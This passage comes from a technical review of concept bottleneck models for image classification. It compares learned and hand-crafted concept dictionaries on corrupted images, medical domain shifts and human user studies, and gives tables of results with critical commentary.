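| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 36.5% | 40.0% | 27.4% | 69.9% |

LM4CV was within 3.5 points of Label-free CBM on every data set. Both rely on CLIP for their concept scores, so learning which phrases to include seems to have made little difference to whether the scores matched the concepts they were named after.

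Some of these figures are close to chance. The 26 listed parts in FunnyBirds are four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings. A complete bird has one part of each type, five in total, so uninformative scores would get about 5/26, or 19%. LM4CV's 22.4% is only slightly better. The comparison somewhat disadvantages LM4CV, because any concept missing from a system's dictionary gets the same score for every picture.

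VLG-CBM's 89.0% on FunnyBirds also warrants some caution, because the model's training labels depend on the class and each FunnyBirds class has its own combination of parts.

Other learned dictionaries have been only partially tested. Debole and colleagues tested LaBo with a fixed list instead of the phrases it would have selected. They left out Discover-then-Name because its concepts can't be set in advance. Its developers had compared its units with human labels for scenes, and the units did worse than CLIP's direct scores. BC-LLM recovered known questions from artificial labels for patient notes, but this mainly tests whether it chooses the right questions, and is a weaker test of whether the answers are correct.

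There seems to be no published test against known concept labels for Kolek and colleagues' hyperplanes, K-Learned, the vectors Res-CBM adds, PCBM-ReD or AnyBottle. K-Learned would be the easiest to test, because each of its queries is a written phrase with a yes/no answer. Researchers could train it on Elements or the robots, with the true attributes among the permitted phrases, and count how often its answers are right. To test a hyperplane, they would first have to name it. They could choose the name using some combinations of shape, colour and texture, then check whether it still fits combinations they had held back.

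## Corrupted images and changed data sources

Most of these tests use new images from the same source as the training images. In practice, the lens may be dirty or the images may come from a different hospital. A learned dictionary might then fail, because it was optimised to separate the classes in the training data. A hand-crafted dictionary should in principle hold up better, since a bird's legs are still red in fog. But an image encoder is usually used to detect the concepts, and fog changes its embeddings whichever concepts are in the dictionary.

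### Concepts cut from training images

Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2024), in *DCBM*, build a dictionary from pieces of the training photographs. A segmentation model, which outlines the objects and parts in a picture, processes about 50 photographs per class. CLIP embeds each outlined region, and k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters, usually 2,048. The centre c of each cluster becomes a concept, and an image with embedding a gets the score

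⟨a, c⟩ / ‖c‖²

A sparse linear classifier predicts the class from these scores. Each concept is named after the closest common English word, but a user can also look at the image regions, which is safer than relying on the name. One ice hockey concept was named "thirds", apparently because a game has three periods.

With a large CLIP model, DCBM reached 77.9% on ImageNet and 81.8% on birds, compared with 83.9% and 85.7% for a linear probe. Prasse and colleagues then compared DCBM with Discover-then-Name, the sparse autoencoder system, on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, embroidery, comics and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

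| Dictionary | Errors on photographs of the 200 classes | Errors on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-Name | 16.4% | 55.2% |
| DCBM, regions from SAM2 | 21.1% | 48.5% |
| DCBM, regions from Grounding DINO | 22.6% | 47.2% |
| DCBM, regions from Mask R-CNN | 22.2% | 44.6% |

DCBM's better result on ImageNet-R is surprising, because its concepts came only from ImageNet photographs, while Discover-then-Name's came from three million varied web pictures. But differences in how the two classifiers were trained could explain the result just as well as the concepts could, because DCBM has 2,048 scores for an embedding of 768 numbers, enough for even random directions to work. The comparison doesn't include a linear probe's error on ImageNet-R, which would have helped to settle this.

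### Ten kinds of corruption

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, compared DCBM, Label-free CBM and post-hoc CBM on corrupted images, using the same CLIP encoder for all three. They trained everything on clean images and corrupted only the test images. Four of the ten corruptions are standard (motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog). The other six imitate faulty sensors, for example with dead pixels, missing rows or spots of dust. Each has five levels of severity.

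DCBM's dictionary has 2,048 concepts for ImageNet and 1,024 for birds. Label-free CBM uses phrases generated by GPT-3, with 4,589 for ImageNet and 329 for birds. Post-hoc CBM uses the same phrases for ImageNet and 112 human-written CUB attributes for birds.

The next table gives accuracy on clean images and average accuracy over the ten corruptions at severity 3. Zero-shot CLIP picks the class whose name is closest to the image, with no training on the data set.

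| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Loss | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 24.7 | 75.8% | 35.1% | 40.7 |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 22.3 | 75.1% | 39.7% | 35.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 22.3 | 77.7% | 50.8% | 26.9 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 50.7% | 17.6 | 55.4% | 41.0% | 14.4 |
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 23.0 | 81.4% | 59.1% | 22.3 |

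The linear probe has the same encoder as the concept models but no concepts, which helps to separate the effect of the encoder from that of the dictionary. On ImageNet, the probe lost 23.0 points, about as much as the concept models did, so the encoder can account for nearly all of the loss there. On birds, the concept models lost between 5 and 18 points more than the probe, which means that something after the encoder made them more fragile.

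The human-written attributes held up best on birds. Their small number doesn't fully explain this, since DCBM reached only about 44% when the researchers cut it to its 128 most stable concepts. The three models also differ in their classifiers and in how they scale the scores, so the lead can't be credited to the attributes alone. In addition, the attribute vectors were fitted to labels on the bird photographs. If these were the voted labels, as the count of 112 attributes suggests, each vector separates groups of species as well as an attribute.

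On ImageNet, Label-free CBM was 3.5 points more accurate than post-hoc CBM on both clean and corrupted images. Both used the same phrases and encoder, so other differences between the methods can affect accuracy by this much.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked how corruption changed each image's embedding, concepts and prediction. At the highest severity on ImageNet, the clean and corrupted embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, but the highest-scoring concept changed for 82% to 91% of images, depending on the model. On birds, it changed for 89% to 100%. In one example, random dead pixels lowered the standardised score of a cockatoo's top concept from +4.4 to +1.6, and DCBM predicted an egret. Motion blur reordered the concepts just as visibly, but the prediction stayed correct. A user could therefore get a badly altered explanation whether the prediction was right or wrong.

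The researchers conclude that corruption largely preserves the embedding's direction and mainly damages the concept scores. This is doubtful for ImageNet, where the linear probe, which uses no concept scores, lost as much accuracy. A cosine of 0.72 is an angle of 44°, which is a large change given that CLIP's image embeddings all lie in a fairly narrow cone. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements don't establish how much of the loss arises at each stage.

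### Removing the least stable concepts

Some concepts moved much more than others. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues compare the score a_k(x) of concept k on each clean training image x with its score on the corrupted versions:

d_k = average of |a_k(corrupted x) − a_k(x)|

The average covers all images, corruptions and severities. For post-hoc CBM on birds, d_k is divided by the standard deviation of the concept's scores on clean images, because the model's concept vectors have no common scale. Most of DCBM's ImageNet concepts have a d_k near 0.05, but the least stable reach about 0.12.

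They then removed the concepts with the highest d_k and retrained the classifier on clean images. As a control, they removed the same number of concepts at random. The last two columns give the change in accuracy on corrupted images, in percentage points.

| Data set and model | Concepts kept | Least stable removed | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, DCBM | 256 of 1,024 | +9.5 | −1.7 |
| Birds, Label-free CBM | 206 of 329 | +3.2 | −1.2 |
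| Birds, post-hoc CBM | 84 of 112 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| ImageNet, DCBM | 1,200 of 2,048 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet, Label-free CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet, post-hoc CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | +0.7 | −0.4 |

Removing unstable concepts lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.5 points, except for post-hoc CBM on birds, where the loss of 1.6 points nearly cancelled the gain. The random control is good evidence that it matters which concepts are removed. The gains were similar when the researchers calculated d_k without one corruption and then tested on it. Some of the ten corruptions are very similar, such as dead pixels and salt-and-pepper noise, which makes this test easier.

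On ImageNet, adjusting the classifier worked about as well as removing concepts. The researchers refitted classifiers on the full dictionaries, choosing the weight penalty that gave the best accuracy on corrupted training images. This raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 points for DCBM and 1.3 for post-hoc CBM, and on clean images by about 3 points for both, but it made Label-free CBM worse. On birds, a similar refit of DCBM lowered accuracy on corrupted images by a point, so the 9.5-point gain there seems to depend on the choice of concepts. However, the smaller DCBM dictionary reached only 44.6%, well below the linear probe's 59.1%.

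DCBM's concepts are fragile partly because some of its image regions are small. On ImageNet, its least stable concepts come from small, thin slivers, and its most stable ones from large, sharp pictures of whole objects. Shrinking the images behind stable concepts to 16 pixels on the shorter side raised the median d_k from 0.044 to 0.106. When the researchers kept 200 concepts, choosing them by d_k beat random choice by 4.7 points, and choosing the largest regions beat it by 2.5. DCBM's developers could therefore avoid some of the fragility by using larger regions when they build the dictionary. However, a picture of a whole object may be little more than an example of its class, and so a poor explanation.

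These results come from one encoder, two main data sets and artificial corruptions. In a further test on CIFAR-10, all three models had between 54% and 56% accuracy at the highest severity, so the choice of dictionary made almost no difference.

### Questions from medical documents

A change of hospital can do more harm than a blurred lens, because a classifier may have learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, try to prevent this with written medical knowledge. Yue Yang had also led the work on LaBo. The new system, KnoBo, has three parts:

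1. GPT-4 reads articles retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research, and writes yes/no questions such as "Is there lung collapse?". The questions must concern something visible and can't name the disease. Each new question also serves as a search term for more articles. The final list has 150 questions.
2. For each question, a language model reads up to 2,000 radiology reports and labels the matching X-rays. A simple classifier on the image embeddings learns to reproduce these labels. Skin photographs had no reports, so GPT-4V, a multimodal model from 2023, wrote descriptions of them.
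3. A linear classifier predicts the disease. A language model decides in advance whether each answer should count for (+1) or against (−1) each disease, and training penalises weights that disagree.

The penalty in the third part is the average of |tanh(w) − s| over all pairs of questions and diseases, where w is a pair's weight and s is the expected sign of that weight.

To test it, the researchers built ten data sets with a confound, a property that correlates with the class in the training images but is not a sign of it. In one data set, the training X-rays show one lung condition in men and another in women, and the test X-rays reverse this. Other confounds are age, race, skin colour, body position and hospital. Ten more data sets have ordinary random splits. The table gives average accuracies.

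| Model | X-rays, same pattern | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary split | Skin, same pattern | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear probe | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| Linear probe, encoder trained on concept labels | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
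| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% | 92.2% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
| LaBo | 93.5% | 34.8% | 72.1% | 89.9% | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

KnoBo did best by far on the reversed images and lost little accuracy on ordinary X-rays, though it lost more on skin images. When the X-rays of two conditions came from different collections, the fully trained network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, and KnoBo's from 91.6% to 52.3%. But each of these tests has two equally common classes, so guessing gives 50%. KnoBo's average of 58.8% on reversed X-rays is only slightly better than that, and it did worse than guessing when the confound was age (38.8%) or body position (45.3%), so it still relies on shortcuts to some extent.

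The written list of questions accounts for less of KnoBo's gain than the paper's title suggests. Post-hoc CBM used the same 150 questions but did no better than the linear probe, because it relied on CLIP's scores and a residual path that can bypass the concepts. Training the encoder on the concept labels and then fitting an ordinary linear probe that uses no named concepts gave most of KnoBo's gain on reversed X-rays, but a smaller share of its gain on skin images.

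LaBo selects its phrases using each data set's own images, so a confound can influence which ones it picks. KnoBo's large lead may not be due to its fixed list alone, because its answers were also better. When Yang and colleagues gave KnoBo plain CLIP scores, it averaged 69.9% overall on X-rays, against 68.1% for LaBo, and 73.4% on skin images, against 75.3%. With both systems relying on CLIP for the answers, neither way of making the list was clearly better, even though KnoBo still had its penalty on the weights.

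The source of the questions also made little difference. The next table compares question lists written from various documents with one that GPT-4 wrote without documents. The confounded figures are averages over the two patterns.

| Source | X-rays, confounded | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, confounded | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without documents | 72.9% | 72.8% | 78.4% | 77.0% |
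| Textbooks | 72.0% | 72.9% | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| Wikipedia | 72.8% | 72.7% | 77.6% | 77.9% |
| StatPearls, a medical reference | 73.4% | 72.0% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| PubMed | 74.3% | 73.1% | 78.3% | 78.1% |

PubMed's advantage over plain prompting is at most 1.4 points, and textbooks did slightly worse than plain prompting on both kinds of confounded images. But the documents also let a doctor look up the passage behind each question.

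### Later medical models

There seems to be no independent replication of KnoBo's tests on all 20 data sets. The closest successor is XpertCausal, which Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, developed with 11 written concepts. A radiologist decided which diseases can cause each finding. The model then computes the probability of a finding as

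1 − (1 − λ) × product of (1 − η) over the diseases present

where η is the strength of the link between a disease and the finding, and λ allows for other causes. Bayes' rule turns the predicted findings into disease probabilities.

With the same concept predictor, the average AUC was 0.797 using the radiologist's links and 0.763 when the model could learn a link between any disease and any finding. Written knowledge can thus help in choosing concepts and in deciding how to use them. The unrestricted model could in principle have learned the radiologist's links, so its different starting values may explain part of the gap. All the X-rays came from one collection, so the experiment doesn't test a change of hospital.

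Correcting the concepts by hand may also help when the data change, but the evidence is mixed. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that it doesn't consistently help on medical images from a new source. In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a concept model for ovarian ultrasound performed about as well as an ordinary model on 644 images outside its training distribution, and refining it through its concepts improved its accuracy.

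### More concepts on RIVAL-10

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer concept list makes a classifier more robust, as it might if one wrong answer then matters less. They used RIVAL-10 with lists of 18, 27 and 36 concepts. People had written the first 18, and a language model added the rest. The team used an image generator with adjustable concepts to change several attributes of a picture at once, and counted how often the predicted class changed. They compared a post-hoc CBM with an ordinary classifier that used the same type of image network.

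With 18 concepts, the predictions hardly ever changed. At the largest number of altered attributes, the CBM's predictions changed 9.29% of the time with 27 concepts and 3.11% with 36, so robustness didn't improve steadily as the list grew. The ordinary classifier's predictions changed 9.42% and 2.65% of the time. It doesn't use the concepts, so most of the difference between the two lists must come from the altered images. The gap between the two models is a better measure of the bottleneck's effect. It was less than half a percentage point in both cases, and the CBM's rate was lower than the classifier's with 27 concepts but higher with 36.

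## Studies of people reading the concepts

Concept dictionaries are meant for people to read, but most researchers evaluate theirs without testing them on people. Of the studies that do involve people, some test whether a concept is easy to name, while others test whether it helps a person predict what the model will do or reach the right decision.

A concept can be easy to name, or help people predict a classifier's output, without helping them classify the image themselves. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) describes LCBM, which learns concepts from images and class labels without written phrases. One concept in its CIFAR-10 dictionary groups animals on light backgrounds, a concept most people could name. Knowing that it is active also helps to predict the classifier's output if the classifier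 relies on backgrounds, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

### Naming a concept

De Santis and colleagues compared LCBM with BotCL, an earlier system that also learns unnamed concepts. Seventy-two people each answered 18 questions, nine about each system. In one task, they looked for the one image out of five that didn't belong to the same concept as the others. In another, they saw four images of a concept and picked a fifth to match. They also named concepts in one or two words.

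With LCBM's concepts, people were up to 25 percentage points better at finding the intruder and up to 64 points better at matching, though the typical advantage was smaller. Their names for a concept also agreed more closely. However, people can find the intruder without agreeing on what the concept is. In one sample question, the intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so people could have picked it for either reason.

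Even when a concept is named correctly, readers can learn little from the name about how LCBM will use the concept. Each active concept comes with a vector of 128 numbers, from which the classifier calculates the concept's weight for that image. The same concept can therefore count for a class in one image and against it in another.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), who developed BotCL, compared its concepts with hand-marked ones in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*. They showed people images with highlighted regions and asked them to choose phrases from a fixed list, or "None of them" if they saw nothing consistent. BotCL had marked some of the regions, the researchers had marked others, and the rest were random scribbles. Twenty participants judged each concept for handwritten digits, and 30 judged each concept for birds.

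| Regions | Digits: people saw something consistent | Digits: pairs who chose the same phrases | Birds: people saw something consistent | Birds: pairs who chose the same phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the researchers | 100% | 84% | 95% | 60% |
| Learned by BotCL | 83% | 58% | 87% | 53% |
| Random scribbles | 12% | 16% | 21% | 20% |

The learned bird concepts came close to the hand-marked ones. But on a measure of how much the descriptions of different concepts overlap, where lower is better, they scored 0.55, barely better than the scribbles at 0.57. People could see that a region showed something but could not tell one concept from another. The hand-marked regions scored only slightly better, at 0.51, so bird parts, or the phrases on the list, may be hard to tell apart.

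*Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison of concept lists. Its 265 participants saw two groups of photographs, such as supermarkets and another type of scene, and chose which list of seven concepts better described what only the first group had. People wrote some of the lists, GPT-4 wrote others, and an algorithm called ECII made the rest by searching Wikipedia's categories for those that best separated the two groups.

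Participants preferred the human list to GPT-4's in 69% of choices and to ECII's in 83%, and they preferred GPT-4's to ECII's in 63%. ECII, the algorithm that fitted its concepts to the data, came last. However, the human writers had seen the photographs, while GPT-4 and ECII had only the labels of the objects in them. No classifier used any of the lists. For the supermarkets, the human list included "Grocery" and "Store", which describe the photographs well but would explain little about why a classifier answered "supermarket".

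### Predicting what the model will do

In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could use named concepts to work out a scene classifier's prediction. They divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups got explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth got example images for each class. For each of ten images, the concept groups marked every concept as present or absent, saw how their answers changed the scores of four classes, and chose the class they thought the model had predicted.

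| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column is based on the class that their marks favoured. The true concept labels led to the model's prediction for every image, so someone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The concepts had ordinary names such as "bed" and "chair", but people missed more than a quarter of those present even when they had only eight to check. Although the names were easy to understand, these groups predicted the model at most five points better than the group with example images, and with about 30 people per group that difference could easily be chance.

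Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, asked 50 people to judge from a model's concepts whether it had classified an image correctly. Each person saw the active concepts for 30 images, with a number showing how much each concept had counted for or against the predicted class. They answered on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to +2 ("almost sure it's right"), and each model's trust score was the average of the answers about it.

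People's trust in a model correlated strongly with precision, the share of displayed concepts that were actually present (0.94), and negatively with the model's accuracy (−0.47). The reported p-values imply that only eight models were compared, so the negative correlation may be due to chance, but there is no sign that people trusted the more accurate models more.

Panousis and Marcos propose a measure called Clarity, which combines precision with accuracy and with sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive:

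Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

Clarity is the harmonic mean of three scores, so it is low if any of them is low. On CUB, one model that used CLIP's scores was 83.2% accurate, but its precision, the share of its active concepts that were correct, was only 15%, so its Clarity was 0.33. A model trained on human attribute labels was 77.5% accurate with 54% precision, and its Clarity was 0.72. Clarity's correlation with trust was 0.97 and precision's was 0.94, but with only eight models this difference is too small to show which is more closely related to trust.

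Both bird models used the same CUB attributes, so the wording of the concepts can't explain the difference in precision. The trust score doesn't measure whether people could tell right predictions from wrong ones, so a model with precise concepts could get high scores for both.

### Making better decisions

The largest study of decisions is by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. In one experiment, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told two sparrow species apart using concepts such as "striped chest". Everyone classified ten items, and the CBM was right about eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to four kinds of support:

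| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's prediction | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Concepts clearly helped compared with no support, but neither form of concept was significantly better than the prediction alone. The clearest sign of a benefit came from the emails the model got wrong. People who saw its concepts classified 68% of these emails correctly, while people who saw only its prediction classified 55% correctly.

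The ability to change concepts made a difference mainly for the sparrows. People changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. Many wrong values remained partly because about a third of the people never changed anything. Without these people, the group's accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, just significantly better than the prediction alone (p = 0.049). But removing them undoes the random assignment, because those who remain may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, since removing the equivalent people from the email experiment made no difference. However, careful people may have had more to gain on the unfamiliar birds.

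The sparrow experiment was also close to a best case for concepts, because the researchers chose photographs that showed all six features and checked the labels by hand. This avoided the usual problem with CUB's voted labels.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology and 104 people playing Blackjack. Seeing concepts such as the total of their cards raised the Blackjack players' accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a weaker one. The gain was significant overall (p = 0.042), but each group had only 13 people.

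Changing the concepts didn't significantly improve the players' decisions, although they agreed with the model more often on moves where they changed concepts (86.7% against 77.1%). Changes by the doctors and by the players with the weaker model generally made the concept values more accurate. Those players' changes also improved the model's predictions, but the doctors' changes didn't improve the skin model's predictions overall. One reason may be that people often moved the sliders just to see what would happen, as they did in 45 of the doctors' 93 changes and 160 of the players' 243.

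The doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 65.6% of the image readings where they changed concepts, compared with 81.8% of those where they didn't. The model diagnosed 70% of the images correctly, so Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helps people trust a model to the right degree. But the doctors chose when to change concepts, and probably did so where they already disagreed with the model. The 65.6% figure is also based on just 32 readings. The experiment had no group of doctors without concepts, so it can't measure whether the concepts improved their diagnoses.

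### Learned and written dictionaries

Apparently no published study has given the same people both a learned and a hand-crafted dictionary for the same classifier and measured how well they decide with each. Bogani and colleagues cite only two notable earlier studies that measured people's performance with concept explanations, one of which is the study of doctors and Blackjack players.

The existing results suggest that a learned dictionary has no general advantage for readers. LCBM's lead over BotCL shows that some learned concepts are much easier to name than others, but BotCL's concepts were somewhat harder to name than hand-marked ones. In an earlier survey, people only slightly preferred learned phrases to random phrases from the same pool. K-Learned solves the naming problem by tying each query to a phrase, but the trust results suggest that people would still notice wrong answers.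 Questions like "UFO" for a jellyfish would also be hard to check. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when people can identify them easily.

A learned dictionary could still help people indirectly by making the classifier more accurate. In the sparrow and email experiments, seeing the prediction alone raised people's accuracy by five or six points, and seeing the six concepts as well added only two to four more. A learned dictionary that makes the predictions several points more accurate might therefore help people more than clearer concepts would. But it might also help less, because people who can't check the concepts may follow the remaining wrong predictions more readily.

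To settle this, researchers could randomly assign people to see explanations from K-Learned or from the GPT list of the same length, keeping the images and number of questions the same. They would need to measure people's decisions separately for the model's right and wrong predictions.

### How many concepts a person can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts per explanation. This recommendation comes mainly from a second part of their study, in which people saw how often explanations of different sizes matched the model's predictions and chose the size they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), while 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. The limit is therefore mostly a preference and might change if longer explanations were much more accurate. But people also recognised a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew, even between 8 and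 16.

People also took 28.8 seconds longer per image when they had 32 concepts to check instead of 8, or 1.2 seconds per additional concept. At that rate, checking all 208 of Label-free CBM's bird phrases against one photograph would take over four minutes, and checking its 4,523 ImageNet phrases would take an hour and a half.

Limiting the number of concepts per class can still leave a reader with thousands of concepts for a single image. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) counted the concepts that affect the score of any class for an ImageNet image. Label-free CBM used 4,238 on average, and VLG-CBM used 3,019, although it had only five per class. Their own system, which learns its concepts from a network's activations and keeps only the strongest for each image, used 42.

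A dictionary of several hundred entries can still be practical if each explanation uses only a few of them. V-IP with Concept-QA averaged about 25 questions on birds, which is within the recommended limit, but about 50 on ImageNet. But none of these user studies tested V-IP, and a chain of 25 questions may be easier or harder to follow than a list of 25 concepts.

*Selective Concept Models* presents a classifier that needs only a fraction of its concepts to reach its best accuracy and lets users choose which ones it uses. The project also collected people's choices of concepts for 900 bird images. Researchers could compare these choices with the questions that a learned dictionary favours.

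Reading the whole dictionary is a separate job that someone does only once. Unnamed concepts take longer to read than written phrases because the reader has to look at example images for each one. Stammer and colleagues add that the classifier may rely on even a well-named concept for the wrong reason, and that someone who knows the subject can spot this more easily in a list of a few dozen concepts.
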